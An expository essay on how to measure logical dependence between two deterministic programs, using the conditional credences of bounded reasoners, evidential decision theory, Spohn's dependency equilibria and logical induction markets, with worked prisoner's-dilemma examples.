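# Measuring Logical Dependence Between Programs by the Conditional Credences of Bounded Reasoners

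## What is being measured, and why a limited reasoner is needed

Two computer programs are logically dependent, to some degree, when information about one program's output is also information about the other's. Ordinary statistical correlation needs quantities that vary, such as height and weight across a population. A deterministic program on a known input has only one possible output, which is mathematically settled before anyone runs the program, so it is unclear at first what there is to correlate. One proposal is to measure dependence using the degrees of belief of a reasoner who lacks the computing power to work out the outputs and is therefore still uncertain about them. The proposal matters most in decision theory, where a player's best choice can depend on how closely an opponent's choice correlates with their own.

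### The prisoner's dilemma between similar programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are two programs, A and B, that play once. Each receives the rules of the game and the other's source code, and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A programmer made B from A by keeping the main routine and rewriting the part that estimates payoffs. Nobody has proved that A and B give the same output.

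An old argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma relies on the players' similarity. In Howard's version, quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), an opponent who reasons very similarly and is in the same situation will reach the same answer, just as two good students do when they add up the same figures. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then possible, and mutual cooperation is better for both players. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and held that similar cognitive abilities suffice for it, a claim that Barasz and colleagues describe as controversial.

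The premise is safe for exact copies, and several theorists wrote programs that cooperate only with an opponent whose source code is identical to their own. Barasz and colleagues call these programs CliqueBots and object that their cooperation is brittle, because two CliqueBots that differ only in how they encode programs as numbers defect against each other. Their own program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But proof doesn't allow for degrees of confidence. Anyone who has to predict A and B is in the position that Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*, where an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about its output before any proof is available.

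### Credences about outputs that are already fixed

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Most credences concern facts that a person has not observed, but some concern facts that a person has not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer. Someone who knows its algorithm may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and only observing the coin removes it. Someone who knows everything about the machine may still be unsure, because it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and they have not had time to find out. This is logical uncertainty, and more thinking removes it without any new observation. Uncertainty about A and B is logical, since their code and inputs are visible.

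A bounded reasoner is one with limited time or memory, who therefore cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. Suppose that a bounded reasoner has studied both programs for an hour and now holds these credences about the four possible pairs of outputs:

| | B cooperates | B defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A defects | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

A conditional credence comes from keeping one row and rescaling it so that it adds up to 1. Given that A cooperates, the credence that B cooperates is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. Given that A defects, it is 0.12/0.40, or 0.3. The conditional difference, Δ, is the gap between the two:

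Δ = P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − P(B cooperates | A defects)

Here Δ is 0.5. Δ can range from −1, when the reasoner is certain that the outputs are opposite, to 1, when the reasoner is certain that they match. It is 0 when the reasoner treats A's output as irrelevant to B's.

*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) offers an alternative to rescaling as a way to read "given that". It adds the output of one computation to a predictor's known facts, lets the predictor think again, and compares its predictions before and after. The two methods can give different results. Let X and Y be hard, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z output 1 when exactly one of them does. If the predictor starts with a credence of one half for each, rescaling leaves Z at one half whether Y is 0 or 1, so the conditional difference is zero. But a predictor that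 learns Y can put all its effort into X, and might reach a credence of 0.8 in the correct value of Z. The arithmetic below uses rescaling because the definition of expected value does.

### What Δ decides

Take a version of the game in which each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b larger than c. To cooperate is to pay. Write p for the credence that B cooperates given that A cooperates, and q for the credence that B cooperates given that A defects, so that Δ = p − q. A's conditional expected payoffs are then:

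- if A cooperates, bp − c
- if A defects, bq

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff exactly when bp − c > bq, which rearranges to bΔ > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, Δ must exceed 1/3. The credences in the table give a Δ of 0.5, so cooperating is better. Its expected payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, compared with 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for defecting.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which chooses the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. A's output does not cause B's, so under causal decision theory A saves c by defecting and loses nothing, whatever the value of Δ. Δ therefore matters only to a player who follows evidential decision theory or another rule that gives weight to logical dependence.

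The same inequality is well known in biology as Hamilton's rule, which states that an altruistic trait spreads when rb > c, where r is a measure of relatedness. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derived it from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's evidential formula for expected value. Skyrms's r is the probability of meeting a cooperator if one cooperates, minus the probability of meeting one if one defects. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, give the same expression for r. The formula applies unchanged to programs, but its probabilities have to be credences instead of frequencies. In a population, a biologist can in principle count how often altruists meet altruists. A and B are a single pair with one pair of outputs, and counting over other pairs of programs would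 first require deciding which pairs resemble this one, which is most of the difficulty.

Δ alone determines the choice only when costs and benefits simply add. Okasha and Martens consider a game in which two cooperators each receive an extra amount d, which can be positive or negative. In that game, rb > c is no longer the right condition for cooperating. For A and B the condition becomes bΔ + dp > c, so the choice depends on p as well as Δ. Let d be −0.8, with b and c as before. A reasoner with credences of 0.8 and 0.3 should now defect, while a reasoner with credences of 0.5 and 0 should cooperate, though Δ is 0.5 for both.

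### Covariance as a second candidate

Statisticians usually measure how two quantities vary together by their covariance, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If each program is scored 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the covariance is the credence that both cooperate minus the product of the credences that each one does. In the table, this is 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.12.

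For yes/no outputs there is an exact link with Δ. Write P(A) for the credence that A cooperates. The credence that both cooperate is P(A)p, and the credence that B cooperates is P(A)p + (1 − P(A))q. Substituting these gives

covariance = P(A)p − P(A)[P(A)p + (1 − P(A))q] = P(A)(1 − P(A))Δ.

The factor P(A)(1 − P(A)) is the variance of A's output. It is largest when P(A) is 1/2 and approaches zero as the reasoner becomes certain of A's output. The correlation coefficient, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both outputs, also shrinks unless the reasoner becomes equally certain of B's output. In the next table, p stays at 0.8 and q at 0.3, and only the credence that A cooperates rises. "Reverse Δ" is the credence that A cooperates given that B does, minus the credence that A cooperates given that B defects.

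| P(A) | Δ | Reverse Δ | Covariance | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

Δ stays the same as a reasoner grows confident, while the other measures shrink. Philosophers of science have found the same contrast among measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *Measuring Confirmation*, Christensen (1999) considers an unseen die roll. The probability of an odd number is 2/3 if the number is low (1 to 3) and 1/3 if it is high, a difference of 1/3. If an agent becomes 99% sure that the number is low, the difference is still 1/3. The more usual measure, which subtracts the plain probability of "odd" from its probability given "low", falls from 1/6 to about 0.003. Christensen counts this stability in favour of the difference, since evidence should not stop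 being evidence once people are confident of it.

This stability has a drawback for a player. When P(A) is 0.99, q depends entirely on the case where A defects, which has a credence of only 0.01, split into 0.003 for B cooperating and 0.007 for B defecting. Shifting half a percentage point changes the split to 0.008 and 0.002 and raises q from 0.3 to 0.8. Δ falls to zero and the advice changes to defection, although the reasoner's overall credence that B cooperates has risen only from 0.795 to 0.8. Δ also depends on direction, as the reverse column shows. At P(A) = 0.99, with b = 3 and c = 1, the same credences favor cooperation for the player running A and defection for the player running B. Covariance is symmetric and changes little under such shifts, but a decision-maker still needs Δ, even where it is fragile, because the condition for cooperating, bΔ > c, does not contain P(A) and so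 covariance alone cannot settle the decision.

### Why an unlimited reasoner gives no measure

We can't make Δ objective by asking an ideal reasoner for it, because a reasoner who has drawn every conclusion that logic allows has no uncertainty about what a halting program outputs. In the theory of probability over mathematical sentences, such a reasoner has coherent credences. Every theorem gets probability 1, and when two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe coherence as the state a reasoner might reach by thinking forever. They also show why it removes uncertainty about programs. If a program halts, the record of its steps proves what it outputs, so the statement of that output is a theorem and gets probability 1.

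Suppose that A and B both cooperate. The unlimited reasoner's table then has a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. The covariance is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and it would also be 0 for any other pair of outputs. The first term of Δ is 1, but the second, the credence that B cooperates given that A defects, is 0/0, which is undefined. If A had defected, the first term would be undefined instead. The same problem arises when A and B are exact copies, the clearest case of dependence, so neither measure can distinguish exact copies from unrelated programs.

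One possible repair is to use a theory of probability that defines conditional credences directly, without division, and so permits a value even when the condition has probability 0. But logic does not determine which value to choose. Because "A defects" is now refutable, assuming it leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows, including both that B cooperates and that B defects. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a bet on whether the googolth digit of π (the one at position 10^100) is odd. A bettor gives each answer a probability of one half. One of the answers is false, and from a false answer it follows that the bettor wins a billion dollars, so the bet seems to be worth at least half a billion.

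The other fix is to give the programs random inputs. An unlimited reasoner can then be uncertain about the inputs and report an ordinary correlation between the outputs. But that correlation measures how often A and B agree over a chosen range of games, not what A's output indicates about B's in the game they are actually playing, where the input is known.

So the reasoner has to be bounded, and its credences must break the ordinary laws of probability somewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a claim can never be less probable than something that implies it. A reasoner that obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that any computable beliefs about logic must leave out some consequences, so the limitation applies to every reasoner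 that a computer could run.

### Three strengths of objectivity

Once the laws of probability no longer fix the credences, we need another way to tell good ones from bad. Getting everything right eventually is not enough. *Inductive Coherence* describes an algorithm that assigns arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation, and gives the correct answer from then on. Such an algorithm could have filled in the table for A and B at random. TsviBT concludes that measures of dependence rely on the predictor's ignorance and can change with its methods and computing resources, and that once a predictor can work out an output, nothing else gives it further information about that output. These measures seem to need a canonical account of good prediction.

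How fully we must specify the reasoner depends on how objective Δ is meant to be. In the strongest sense, a measure is objective if it has the same value for all reasoners. No conditional credence is objective in this sense, because an unlimited reasoner has no Δ and a careless reasoner can have any Δ. A weaker sense requires agreement only among reasoners who meet a stated standard and have the same compute budget, which is the amount of computation they may do before we read off their credences. Late digits of π suggest that such agreement is possible. If no efficient method predicts these digits, then good reasoners without the time to compute one should all give about 10% to its being a 7, even though its value is certain. It is much less clear whether good reasoners would also agree on Δ for two complicated programs.

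In the weakest sense, Δ is relative to one reasoner. It is a fact about that reasoner, which others can examine and report correctly, but a second reasoner with a different Δ may not have made a mistake. Δ can still guide the first reasoner's own choices, though it is harder to describe as a correlation between the programs.

Five views compete over where the measure should come from:

- The deciding agent's own credence is enough, since the agent has to choose by its own lights in any case.
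- The credences should be the prices set by a logical inductor, an algorithm that prices mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profit from it.
- They should come from a heuristic estimator, the kind of algorithm studied in the Alignment Research Center's *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, open to revision by further arguments.
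- They should come from an optimal polynomial-time estimator, an efficient algorithm whose average squared error no other efficient algorithm beats by more than a negligible amount.
- Dependence lies in the workings of the programs themselves, and a reasoner's credences are at most evidence of it.

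## The view that the deciding agent's own credence is enough

The simplest answer is that the credences of the agent who has to choose should define Δ. Player A decides by comparing bΔ with c, and in evidential decision theory Δ is calculated from A's own conditional credences. Using someone else's credences would make A act on information that A lacks, or ignore information that A has. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella likewise uses their own credence that it will rain, without first settling whether rain has an objective probability. On this view, the correlation between two programs consists entirely in the agent's credences, so if A gives high credence to the outputs matching, the decision requires no further fact about how the programs are correlated.

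### Why a track record is no substitute

A's credences can't simply be replaced with a record of how often the two programs have agreed. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that correlation between decisions only makes sense if probabilities are degrees of belief. Seeing one agent cooperate raises our credence that a similar agent will cooperate too. But if two similar agents make the same decision every time, neither decision varies, so the covariance in the record is zero, however alike the agents are.

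Counting agreements doesn't work either. Suppose A has always cooperated, and B is a program that outputs "cooperate" without reading its input. They have agreed every time, yet A would do better by defecting, since B will cooperate regardless. If A knows how B works, A's credences give the right result. A is certain that B will cooperate whatever A does, so p and q are both 1 and Δ is 0.

The view can also explain why dependence comes in degrees. Suppose an oracle examines two completely specified programs and answers yes or no to whether they carry out the same algorithm in different code. A's credence can still lie anywhere in between, because A may not know which program the opponent runs, what situation the opponent is in, or what the oracle would answer. When A can see the code and inputs, only uncertainty about the oracle's answer remains.

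The earlier credences of 0.8 and 0.3 could come from this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that the programs are equivalent, and learning A's output alone would not change it. If the programs are not equivalent, the reasoner treats B's output as unrelated to A's and gives B a 0.6 chance of cooperating. Then p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and q is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Δ is 0.5, the same as the credence that the programs are equivalent.

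*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) represents partial similarity in much the same way. Every other player either uses an equivalent decision procedure or acts independently of the agent, and the agent is unsure which. This division is crude because programs can share a good deal without being equivalent. It is also awkward to apply to people, because no two humans run exactly the same algorithm. An oracle with a strict standard might therefore always answer no, and anyone who learned this would have a Δ of zero with everybody else.

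### How other evidence reduces Δ

If b = 2 and c = 1, a selfish player needs a Δ above 0.5 to cooperate. Kindness lowers this requirement. If A values each unit of B's payoff at k units of its own, the benefit A gives to B is worth kb to A, and the condition becomes approximately Δ + k > 0.5. (Counting the cost B bears when it cooperates subtracts kΔ/2 from the left side.) A Δ that is too small to justify cooperation by itself can therefore be enough when combined with kindness.

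The hard part is estimating Δ. Two strangers who face the same dilemma probably have a Δ above zero, since their deliberations have something in common, but it could be tiny. A may also have other evidence about what they have in common, and this evidence can screen off A's own choice, meaning that the choice adds nothing once A has the evidence. For example, if A has watched many similar programs play, A's own choice adds little to what A already expects of B.

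For example, suppose that A and B share a main routine that favors either cooperation or defection, and that A starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. If the routine favors cooperation, every program built on it has an 80% chance of cooperating, independently of the others. If it favors defection, the chance is 20%. A's output is then evidence about B's only because it is evidence about the routine. The table shows how Δ changes when A first observes other programs built on the same routine.

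| What A has seen | Credence that the routine leans toward cooperation | Credence that B cooperates | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 programs, of which 3 cooperated | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 10 programs, of which 8 cooperated | 0.9998 | 0.80 | 0.0005 |

With k = 0.2, A should cooperate before seeing anything and defect after watching four programs, even though B has become more likely to cooperate.

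Δ can also arise through prediction. If B cooperates only with players it expects to cooperate, then A's output is evidence about B's prediction, and so about B's output, even when the two programs have little in common. But B bases its prediction partly on A's past behavior and its own experience with similar programs, and A may already know about both. Only the part of the prediction that tracks A's still undecided choice contributes to Δ.

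Oesterheld illustrates the effect of knowledge with a game for 20 people. Each can either give $2 to every other participant or take $5 for themselves. If all of them cooperate, each gets $38, and if all of them defect, each gets $5. If Δ is the same for each of the 19 others, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 19 × 2 × Δ > 5, so a Δ of about 0.13 is enough. One participant has already written a C on a postcard when a postal worker, who has become an almost perfect predictor of these games, tells them that 18 of the 19 others will defect. The participant's own choice is now almost no evidence about what the others will do, so Δ is close to zero and the participant switches to defection. The postal worker has told everyone else much the same thing, and all but one of them reason in the same way. A player who knows that everyone else will cooperate also does best by defecting.

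Oesterheld's summary, "lack of knowledge is evidential power", fits the view well, since the relevant ignorance is the agent's own. But "the agent's own credence" is ambiguous, because a participant has one Δ before hearing the prediction and another afterwards. Oesterheld favors updatelessness, which means doing what one would have committed to before receiving the information. An updateless participant would still cooperate after hearing the postal worker. Anyone who identifies the correlation with the agent's credence must therefore also say which moment's credence they mean.

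### Models that start from the credences

Formal models of this kind of cooperation usually take the conditional credences as inputs. Treutlein models evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents in distant parts of a large universe can benefit one another because their decisions are evidence about each other. Each player has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and has credences about the other players' types. For every combination of types, the model includes a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions. Treutlein interprets these distributions as "subjective credences" and calculates the expected payoff of each action by conditioning on it. Treutlein explicitly sets aside the nature of the dependencies and how to tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent.

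The solution concept in this model comes from Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each player's action is best given fixed credences about the other player. In a dependency equilibrium, those credences can change with the action. The equilibrium is a joint distribution over both players' actions in which every action with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff for the player who takes it. Spohn applies it to a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, A's first:

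| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, but there are many dependency equilibria. Write x for the credence that A cooperates. One family of equilibria gives these probabilities:

- both cooperate: x(1 + x)/2
- only A cooperates: x(1 − x)/2
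- only B cooperates: x(1 − x)/2
- both defect: (1 − x)(2 − x)/2

At x = 0.5 the four probabilities are 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. The credence that B cooperates is 0.75 if A does and 0.25 if A does not. Cooperating is worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to A, and defecting is worth 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5. The two actions are equally good, so A can give positive probability to both, and so can B.

For other values of x, p is (1 + x)/2 and q is x/2. Δ is therefore 0.5 for every x, exactly at the threshold, and both actions are worth 1 + x. As x rises from 0 to 1, the outcome changes from certain mutual defection, worth 1 to each player, to certain mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each. At each end, one action has probability zero, and Spohn takes the credence conditional on that action to be a limit of cases in which every action is possible.

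The requirement that credences and choices fit together rules out very little. Players can satisfy it if they are sure that both will defect or sure that both will cooperate. Treutlein generalizes a result of Spohn's that shows how permissive the requirement is: if a definite plan of action for every player leaves them all at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium would, that plan is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein also assumes that the players have the same conditional beliefs, but calls this assumption "too restrictive" unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings their beliefs together.

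Treating the credences as inputs is also difficult because an agent cannot always finish forming its conditional credences before it begins to choose. Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, since each player's action seems to depend on the other's, but proposes that a common cause may entangle the two players' decision situations. The players remain free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect, so Δ would depend partly on what they decide. Treutlein reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. While A works out what B would do given each of A's actions, B is working out the same thing about A, and A can change the answer by committing to respond in a certain way.

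### Which number the agent should have

The view explains how an agent should use its Δ, but not which Δ it should have. The laws of probability narrow the options only slightly. If A's output is always the opposite of B's, and B's is always the opposite of C's, then A and C always match, so an agent cannot coherently believe that all three pairs are opposites. More generally, Oesterheld shows that among n agents, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For a single pair, this allows any value from −1/4 to 1/4.

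Oesterheld also offers the rule that if an agent acts only because of some reason, its action is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Someone who cooperates because of the argument from similarity learns nothing from doing so about 19 opponents who make fun of that argument. The rule is good for identifying cases where Δ is zero, but it is less help in deciding between 0.3 and 0.6, which lead to opposite choices when b = 2 and c = 1. Oesterheld doubts there is a simple general method and suspects the answer depends on an agent's prior beliefs, but still thinks it makes more sense to speak of a correct solution than to suppose there is none.

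Suppose that A glances at the name of B's file and arrives at a Δ of 0.9. According to the view, A should cooperate. A defender can reply that A chose correctly given its credences, and that a separate theory should explain what was wrong with them. This works for rain because forecasters can test their forecasts against weather records and physical models. But for A and B, the view leaves the original problem to that separate theory, which would have to explain which credences about uncomputed outputs are reasonable.

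### The agent's number and an observer's

The gap matters most to an outside observer, who has to forecast A's and B's credences to forecast whether they will cooperate. With b = 2 and c = 1, if A's Δ is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, then A cooperates and B defects. The observer's own Δ for the pair might have any value, so using it in place of theirs could give the wrong forecast.

Suppose that A and B are exact copies, but neither has had time to compare the two listings. Each has a Δ of 0.2 and defects. An observer who has compared the listings, but has not yet worked out what the programs do, is certain that the outputs match and has a Δ of 1. If the observer assumed that the players also had a Δ of 1, it would wrongly predict mutual cooperation. To predict correctly, the observer has to distinguish its own Δ from each player's.

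More knowledge does not always bring a reasoner closer to some true value of Δ, so the observer's greater knowledge does not show that the observer's number is the real correlation or that the players underestimated it. The players' ignorance did leave each of them worse off by 1 than mutual cooperation would have. But the postal worker knew more than any of the participants, and passing that knowledge on reduced Δ to almost nothing. Nineteen of the 20 ended up with $7 and the lone cooperator with nothing, when all of them could have had $38. If the observer of the two copies went on to work out their output, one of the observer's own conditional credences would become undefined.

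The agent's credence is therefore objective only in the weakest sense. If A puts Δ at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.4, the agent's credence cannot settle their disagreement, and they may never agree even with further reasoning.

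## The view that a logical inductor's prices supply the measure

Betting is one way to settle a disagreement between a Δ of 0.6 and a Δ of 0.4. If a player's credences are unreasonable, someone who spots the mistake should be able to keep winning money from that player until the credences change. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into a standard for bounded reasoners. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from its credences while risking only a limited amount. On this view, Δ should come from a logical inductor's credences, whatever the players believe.

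The standard is weaker than an older one because it permits some guaranteed losses. According to the classical "Dutch book" argument, people whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together are guaranteed to lose money. But a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can also guarantee a win against anyone who has not, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact could avoid all such losses.

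### Shares, theorems and traders

In an imaginary market, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market posts a price between $0 and $1 for every share, and it will buy or sell at that price. The price serves as a credence, so a price of 60 cents for "A cooperates" means a credence of 0.6. Levine suggests using such prices as the graded confidence that a player needs before it has a proof.

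A separate program, the deductive process, produces a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If A and B both halt, their outputs eventually appear on the list, though this may take a very long time.

Each trader is also a program. Every day it outputs orders to buy or sell shares of sentences, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The orders must vary continuously with those prices, so they cannot jump from a large purchase to a large sale at some threshold price. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

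Many shares will not pay out for a long time, so the definition has to value them in the meantime. An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence is a plausible world on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem published by then. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its cash and shares, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

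Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5, and each later purchase earns a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. This trader exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process publishes "A cooperates or B cooperates" while shares in the two halves cost 20 and 30 cents. One of each costs 50 cents in total and is worth at least $1 in every plausible world, although neither output is known. Trades like this make prices fit the logical relationships between sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that if an efficient program can list sets of sentences, each with exactly one true member, the prices within each set come to add up to 1, even when the true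 one is very hard to find. The four possible pairs of outputs in a game between two programs form such a set.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

In a market that meets the criterion, prices must depend on the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this circularity with an algorithm that merges all the traders into one and then finds prices at which the merged trader cannot profit.

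The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, admitting the kth trader on day k. For every whole number b, it creates a copy of that trader that can lose at most b dollars, and multiplies the copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The merged trader places the sum of these orders. Because the multipliers shrink, its total losses cannot exceed $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, some copy of it would do so within its budget, and the merged trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit. The algorithm therefore only needs to prevent the merged trader from exploiting the market.

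Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the merged trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the merged trader either places no order, buys at $1 or sells at $0, none of which can make a profit. To set the prices for day n, the algorithm searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so neither the merged trader nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

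A small case shows how the prices combine the traders' opinions. Suppose that on day 2 the only two traders admitted both trade in "A cooperates". At a price of x, the first orders 0.9 − x shares and the second orders 0.3 − x, where a negative order is a sale. Adding up each trader's copies gives the first a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4. Their orders cancel when

(0.9 − x)/2 + (0.3 − x)/4 = 0,

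which gives x = 0.7. If the list had named the same two traders in the opposite order, x would be 0.5.

### Conditional prices as bets

Dividing prices gives conditional prices, just as dividing credences gave conditional credences. At the earlier credences, the price of "B cooperates" given "A cooperates" is again 0.8. Traders can bet on this number using ordinary shares. They buy one share of "both cooperate" for 48 cents and sell 0.8 shares of "A cooperates", which also brings in 48 cents. The combination costs nothing and has these results:

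| Outcome | Share bought | Shares sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1.00 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| A defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is equivalent to buying "B cooperates" for 80 cents, with a full refund if A defects. A trader who thinks 0.8 is too low can profit from that opinion without a view on what A will do. The matching contract for the other term of Δ consists of buying one share of "A defects and B cooperates" and selling 0.3 shares of "A defects".

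The prices on a given day may be inconsistent. If "both cooperate" costs 12 cents and "A cooperates" costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional prices at 1, and they also set the conditional price to 1 when the condition has a price of zero.

"Logical Induction" proves, as its main theorem about conditional prices, that conditioning a logical inductor produces another logical inductor. Replacing every price, on every day, with the conditional price given a chosen sentence yields a market that meets the criterion relative to the old theorems plus that sentence. The theorem also allows a growing list of conditions, provided that an efficient program generates the list and the prices on day n are conditional on the first n sentences together. The proof uses conditional contracts. If a trader could exploit the new market, a second trader could copy it in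 the original market by replacing each share with a contract. The contracts would match the first trader's results, up to a small fixed loss, wherever the condition holds, and would net to zero wherever it fails. The second trader would then exploit the original market, which is impossible.

The theorem guarantees very little for a single pair of halting programs, although it seems to be what the view needs, since Δ is built from conditional credences. If A cooperates, then "A defects" contradicts the theorems. The market conditional on "A defects" still meets the criterion, but any prices would, because no plausible worlds remain once the contradiction is proved, and without them no trader's holdings can grow without limit.

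Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Until a false sentence is disproved, market prices have to allow for the possibility that it is true. They expect the conditional prices to be sensible until then, but they have no proof. The same gap can let one trader determine an agent's beliefs about an action that the agent then never takes.

### Programs that play many games

The criterion has much more to offer when A and B play a long series of games. Let A_n and B_n be their outputs on the nth input, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Suppose that each program outputs 1 half the time, and that the two outputs are equal 90% of the time:

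| | B_n = 1 | B_n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A_n = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A_n = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

These are frequencies over the whole series. The programs are slow, so on day n no efficient trader has had time to find out what happens in game n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem for such cases, which applies to a sequence of sentences under three conditions:

- An efficient program can write down the nth sentence, though it need not be able to tell whether the sentence is true.
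- The axioms settle every sentence in the sequence.
- The sequence is pseudorandom with some frequency f. Take any efficient rule for picking out infinitely many of the sentences, including rules that look at the market's own prices up to that day. Among the sentences it picks, the proportion that are true must always tend to f.

If all three hold, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to f as n grows.

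The proof again describes a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. Suppose the price of "A_n = 1 and B_n = 1" kept falling below 40 cents. A trader could buy on those days, while never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. "Buy when the price is below 40 cents" is an efficient rule for picking out games, so about 45% of the shares would pay $1. The trader would gain at least 5 cents a share on average, so its profits would grow without limit while the amount at risk stayed small. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price can fall below 40 cents on only finitely many days.

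Now apply the theorem to the four sentences that Δ requires. The prices of "A_n = 1" and "A_n = 0" both tend to 0.5. The price of "A_n = 1 and B_n = 1" tends to 0.45, and that of "A_n = 0 and B_n = 1" to 0.05. Therefore:

- the price of B_n = 1 given A_n = 1 tends to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9
- the price of B_n = 1 given A_n = 0 tends to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1
- Δ tends to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

Dividing by the prices of the conditions is safe because those prices tend to 0.5 rather than zero. The argument does not use the theorem about conditioning, because that theorem does not cover a market that switches to a new condition every day.

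It is not enough for each program's outputs to look random separately. Suppose that A's outputs are pseudorandom and that B copies A except in every tenth game, where it does the opposite. The frequencies in the table are unchanged, so the correlation computed from the overall totals is still 0.8. But traders can easily find this pattern, so a logical inductor's Δ would tend to 1 in the ordinary games and to −1 in every tenth game. These values are much more useful to a player who knows which game is next. Garrabrant and colleagues cover such cases with a stronger version of the theorem, in which the frequency may change from day to day.

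In the original example, with no such pattern, betting settles the disagreement between the players. Suppose one player has conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.2, for a Δ of 0.6, and the other has 0.7 and 0.3, for a Δ of 0.4. Both offer bets at those odds. Over 1,000 games, a trader who bought a contract on "B cooperates if A does" in every game would win about $50 from the first player and $100 from the second. Both players are wrong, and they would keep losing money until each had a Δ of 0.8.

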